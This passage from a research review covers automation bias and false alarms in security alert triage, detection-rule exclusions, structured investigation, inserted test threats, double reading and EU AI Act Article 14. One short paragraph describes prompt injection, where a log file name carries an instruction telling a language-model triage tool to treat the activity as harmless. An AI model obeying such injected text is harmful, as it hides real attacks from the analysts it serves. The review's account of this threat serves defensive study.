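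Research on automated alert screening is weakest in its evidence. Ndichu and colleagues sorted 87 core studies by the kind of evidence they used.

| Purpose of the software | Real operations or real SOC data | Public test data or detailed simulation | Limited or artificial data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alerts | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Ranking alerts | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Linking related alerts | 0 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
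| Language-model assistance | 2 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| All | 9 | 65 | 13 | 87 |

Only two of the nine studies are peer-reviewed tests of a remedy by outside teams. Some of the survey's authors helped write four of the other seven, which they disclose, and colleagues without that conflict graded those four. A fifth study, by Yang and colleagues, measured alerts at the supercomputing center but didn't test a remedy. The last two of the seven are a software company's trial of its own product and a field study that had not been through peer review.

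Good results on one network may not carry over to another. For example, a model may learn to treat a certain computer as always harmless because it was the company's own scanner during training. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment. Models also often learn from analysts' past decisions, so if tired analysts dismissed real attacks, the models may learn to dismiss similar ones.

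Language models can search for evidence and explain a verdict as well as rank an alert. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides triage among several language-model agents. One agent identifies the kind of alert, others search logs and user records, and another combines the findings into a report. The system escalates the alert if any line of investigation warrants it.

| System | Reported false-positive rate | Median time per alert |
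|---|---|---|
| One model without tools | 29.8% | 28 seconds |
| One model with search tools | 24.9% | 45 seconds |
| CORTEX | 14.2% | 152 seconds |

The test used records of real investigations rather than live operations, and several of the researchers work for the security company Fluency Security. The number of missed threats is unclear because the researchers list recall (sensitivity) among their measures but don't report it. For alerts that needed action, they report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 0.78, which is compatible with any sensitivity from 64% to 100%. Their definition of the false-positive rate is also confusing, because it refers to wrong "non-actionable predictions", which would normally be misses.

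There is even less evidence on analysts who use such tools. In Microsoft's own trial of its Security Copilot, 149 novices worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with the assistant. The trial was unblinded, and Ndichu and colleagues point out that nobody has independently replicated it.

Time savings also depend on what people do with the AI's answer. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring them by dividing the time an alert takes without AI by the total time with it, including waiting, checking the answer and switching between tools. Suppose an analyst normally needs five minutes for an alert, but with AI waits 152 seconds for the model's verdict and then spends three minutes checking it. The total is about five and a half minutes. In this example, the model saves time only if the analyst can do something else while waiting or checks less carefully, and less careful checking makes automation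 bias more likely.

An attacker can also try to influence the model through text that ends up in a log. A file name, for example, may include an instruction to treat the activity as harmless. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Few of the studies in the survey tested their systems against attackers trying to fool them.

### Exceptions that outlive their reasons

Analysts can stop alerts from a known harmless cause by adding an exclusion to a detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many organizations use. Contributors added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in only 304. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

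For example, one rule watches for programs reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, because attackers do this to steal passwords. In 2021, a contributor added one line that exempted a standard Windows program. The change stopped false alarms, but the file included no note on when to review the exemption.

Exclusions probably last because they stop the alerts that would otherwise prompt someone to review the rule. Removing an exclusion also takes more knowledge than adding one, since someone has to find out why it exists and whether the harmless activity still occurs.

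At the end of the study, 63 of 71 exclusions (89%) were still in place on rules that were the only ones covering a method of attack, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with some backup. This suggests that nobody was prioritizing the riskiest exclusions, although 71 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference.

An old exclusion can still be safe, because a backup program can stay harmless for years. The danger depends on whether an attacker can imitate the excluded program. Among exclusions based on a file's name or location, an attacker could satisfy 64% by giving an ordinary program the right file name, without special privileges. *The Exclusion Ratchet* recommends starting a review with the 12% that are both easy to imitate and broad. Reviewers can usually leave alone the 18% that name one file in a protected location.

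These figures come from a shared public collection, so a company that tunes rules for its own network may behave differently. Only one person checked the automated method for identifying exclusions, and the study did not count attacks that exclusions let through. Giving each exclusion an owner and an expiry date would at least prompt a review, though the false alarms would return if the owner ignored the reminder and let the exclusion expire.

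### Practice with failures, and accountability

People who have only seen an aid succeed have little reason to check it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice, although the training did not fully eliminate inadequate checking. Participants who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

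This kind of practice teaches people not only that the aid can fail, but also what a failure looks like and which evidence reveals it. Trainers still have to keep failures reasonably rare, because people may learn to reject good advice if an aid is right 95% of the time at work but only half the time in training.

Whether accountability reduces automation bias seems to depend partly on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found less automation bias among students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier attempt to make professional pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps the pilots already felt so responsible that the experimenters could add little.

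Holding reviewers accountable for only one kind of error can make the other worse, as with the security analysts who escalate doubtful alarms because they fear blame. A manager who wants balanced decisions would have to consider both misses and false reports, and weigh them by the harm they do.

### A structured investigation

Junior analysts often work from habit and may stop investigating as soon as an alert looks familiar. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, worked with a commercial SOC to develop a 13-step investigation process with four stages. Analysts first consider whether the alert is relevant, including how easily its rule can be triggered. They then look for related alerts, examine how the affected computer behaved, and look for evidence that an attack succeeded. The steps guide what analysts look for, but analysts still make the decision themselves.

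Ten junior analysts each judged 80 alerts, five with the process and five without it. The researchers had an answer key for a quarter of the alerts, including all those caused by attacks they had injected. The last row of the table comes from subtracting these answers from each group's total.

| Result | With the process | Without the process |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly escalated | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
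| Correctly dismissed | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| Escalated among alerts with no answer key | 25 of 300 (8%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |

On the alerts with an answer key, the group using the process caught more threats without making more false reports. Its discriminability (d′) was about 2.8, compared with 2.0 for the other group, so the gain didn't come only from reporting more readily. But the group using the process also escalated more of the remaining alerts. None of those came from an injected attack, so some of the extra escalations were probably false, and the true improvement in discriminability may be smaller.

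The researchers taught the process to the first five recruits and not to the next five, instead of assigning analysts at random. Three of the untrained analysts made 12 of their group's 15 misses, while the other two did about as well as the trained group, so ordinary differences between recruits could explain part of the result. An analyst who helped design the process also trained the first group and wrote the answer key. The result is still among the more useful ones on reviewers, because the participants worked at the SOC and used realistic tools.

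A fixed structure can fail when an attack doesn't fit it, or when people fill in the steps after making up their minds. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts sometimes justified a decision by repeating the alert's name. Requiring analysts to record a fact from another source would make this harder.

### Staffing and breaks

More staff can give each reviewer time to check alerts. The chemical-plant experiments suggest this time matters most when precision is very low. Extra staff won't help much if the evidence is missing, or if managers respond by sending each person more alerts.

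More frequent breaks could increase needless recalls, because mammogram readers became stricter about recalling patients as they worked through a batch. In the Norwegian study, cancer detection also fell, so breaks might also help readers find some cancers they would otherwise miss. A schedule designed only to keep people alert would ignore this tradeoff.

### Inserted test threats

Airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards whether they found it. The method measures performance, gives feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and makes targets more frequent.

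Laboratory studies support the last two uses. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from becoming too strict about reporting targets when targets were rare, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback did work, and people then kept a better criterion during periods with few targets and no feedback. Becker and colleagues' probe trials, described earlier, also helped.

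A SOC could do something similar. In the intrusion example, adding 100 test attacks to the daily queue would raise the share of alerts worth reporting from 0.2% to about 1.2%. Reviewing the tests at 12 alerts an hour would take more than eight hours of reviewers' time. Five of every six attacks in the queue would be tests. If reviewers could recognize the tests, or assumed that a dramatic alert was one, they might neglect a real attack. The tests therefore need to look realistic, and the system should reveal them only after the reviewer has decided.

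SAIBERSOC was built to make such tests practical for network monitoring. It combines recorded pieces of attacks, adjusts the addresses to fit the organization, and adds the result to the traffic. Because the researchers know what they inserted, they can score each report automatically. The student experiment showed that the method could detect the effect of a small change in the rules, but did not test whether regular injections improve analysts' performance.

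Telling people that a test is coming, and rewarding hits without penalizing false reports, can make them as ready to see attacks as a warning from headquarters does. The students in the experiment knew that there would be at least one attack, could report up to five, and lost nothing for a wrong answer. They submitted 162 reports, of which only 48 described an injected attack. The researchers had found no sign of other attacks in the background traffic, so most of the remaining 114 reports were probably false.

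### A second test and a second reader

A second test is most useful if its errors have different causes from the detector's. Suppose an intrusion alert has odds of 1 to 505 of being real, and a second test detects 95% of attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless alerts. A positive result raises the odds to about 1 to 27. If the second test instead wrongly confirms half of the harmless alerts, because the activity that set off the detector also sets off the test, a positive result raises the odds only to about 1 to 266.

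Requiring a second positive result also creates another chance to miss a threat. If the reviewer recognizes 90% of real attacks and the test confirms 95% of those, about 14% of attacks go unreported. A test as insensitive as the Fox vehicle's air sampling would miss far more.

A second reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the first. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly reports 5% of harmless alerts.

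| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts reported |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can report | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two independent reviewers who must agree | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two reviewers with mostly shared misses, either of whom can report | about 8% | 5% to 9.75% |

In the last row, 8% of attacks look harmless to anyone using that screen, perhaps because it omits the relevant log. Each reviewer also misses about 2% of the remaining attacks through individual mistakes. A second reviewer using the same screen catches nearly all of these mistakes, but not the 8% that look harmless to both, so the miss rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. Giving the second reviewer another source of evidence would help more than asking them to look harder.

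Knowing the first reviewer's verdict can create further shared errors, because people may defer to a colleague much as they defer to a machine. *Blinded Double Reading Yields a Higher Programme Sensitivity Than Non-Blinded Double Reading at Digital Screening Mammography* (Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) compared second readers in a Dutch breast screening program who knew the first reader's decision with second readers who did not. Hiding the decision led to higher sensitivity but also to more women being referred for further tests. We would expect both results from the table if hiding the decision makes the readers more independent and either reader can prompt a referral.

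A team can sometimes get most of the benefit of a second reader by having them review only a sample, or only cases where a miss would be very serious. Whoever designs the process has to decide in advance what happens when the two readers disagree. If every disagreement goes to a senior colleague who sees both opinions, the decision may again depend on which reader sounded more confident.

### Records of the source, and feedback on the outcome

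A report should include who observed the evidence, when and where, and whether the sender saw it or is passing on someone else's account. This would help a commander distinguish five sightings from one sighting repeated five times. The report should also include its current status, such as precaution, confirmed or canceled. At Kenwood High School, the alert had been canceled, but it could be forwarded without the cancellation.

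Few experiments have measured how much such records reduce false reports. The records also fail when the form is too long to complete in an emergency, as the missing NBC-1 reports in Kuwait suggest. Software can fill in the time, device and original message, so the person only has to add what they saw. A short identification number would let everyone attach later information to the same report, provided that the number is never reused the way the computers reused one in the Vincennes case.

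Feedback on outcomes helped Mackworth's observers. Reviewers need feedback on both their misses and their false alarms, but most missed threats stay hidden. In the intrusion example, the reviewer dismisses about 9,500 alerts a day, two of which are real. A supervisor who carefully rechecked 100 of them each day, chosen at random, would find a missed attack about once every seven weeks, which is too seldom to teach an individual much. Inserted threats can provide faster feedback on misses, and investigations of the reviewer's reports can reveal false alarms. The random checks are still worth some effort because they may reveal kinds of attack that nobody thought to include in the tests.

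### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

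These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that prioritize emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

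Even then, many of the detectors described earlier will fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Under its introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so an ordinary intrusion detector will often not be high-risk.

Evidence that awareness of automation bias prevents it is weak. In Skitka's experiment with students working alone or in pairs, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because people can apply a warning to check the machine's advice whenever advice appears, but nothing reminds them to look for a problem when the machine gives no alert.

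*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that neither explicit training about automation bias nor display prompts to verify automated information had a detectable effect on professional pilots.

A provider could therefore satisfy Article 14's wording about awareness with a warning that changes little. The parts about interpreting and overriding the output are more promising, if they lead providers to put contrary evidence where the reviewer will see it. There is also better evidence for practice with realistic failures than for warnings, though it comes mainly from small laboratory studies.

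Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, an organization may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring both to agree should prevent many false identifications but also reject more correct ones. The protection will be much weaker if both people compare the same blurred image with the same suggested match.
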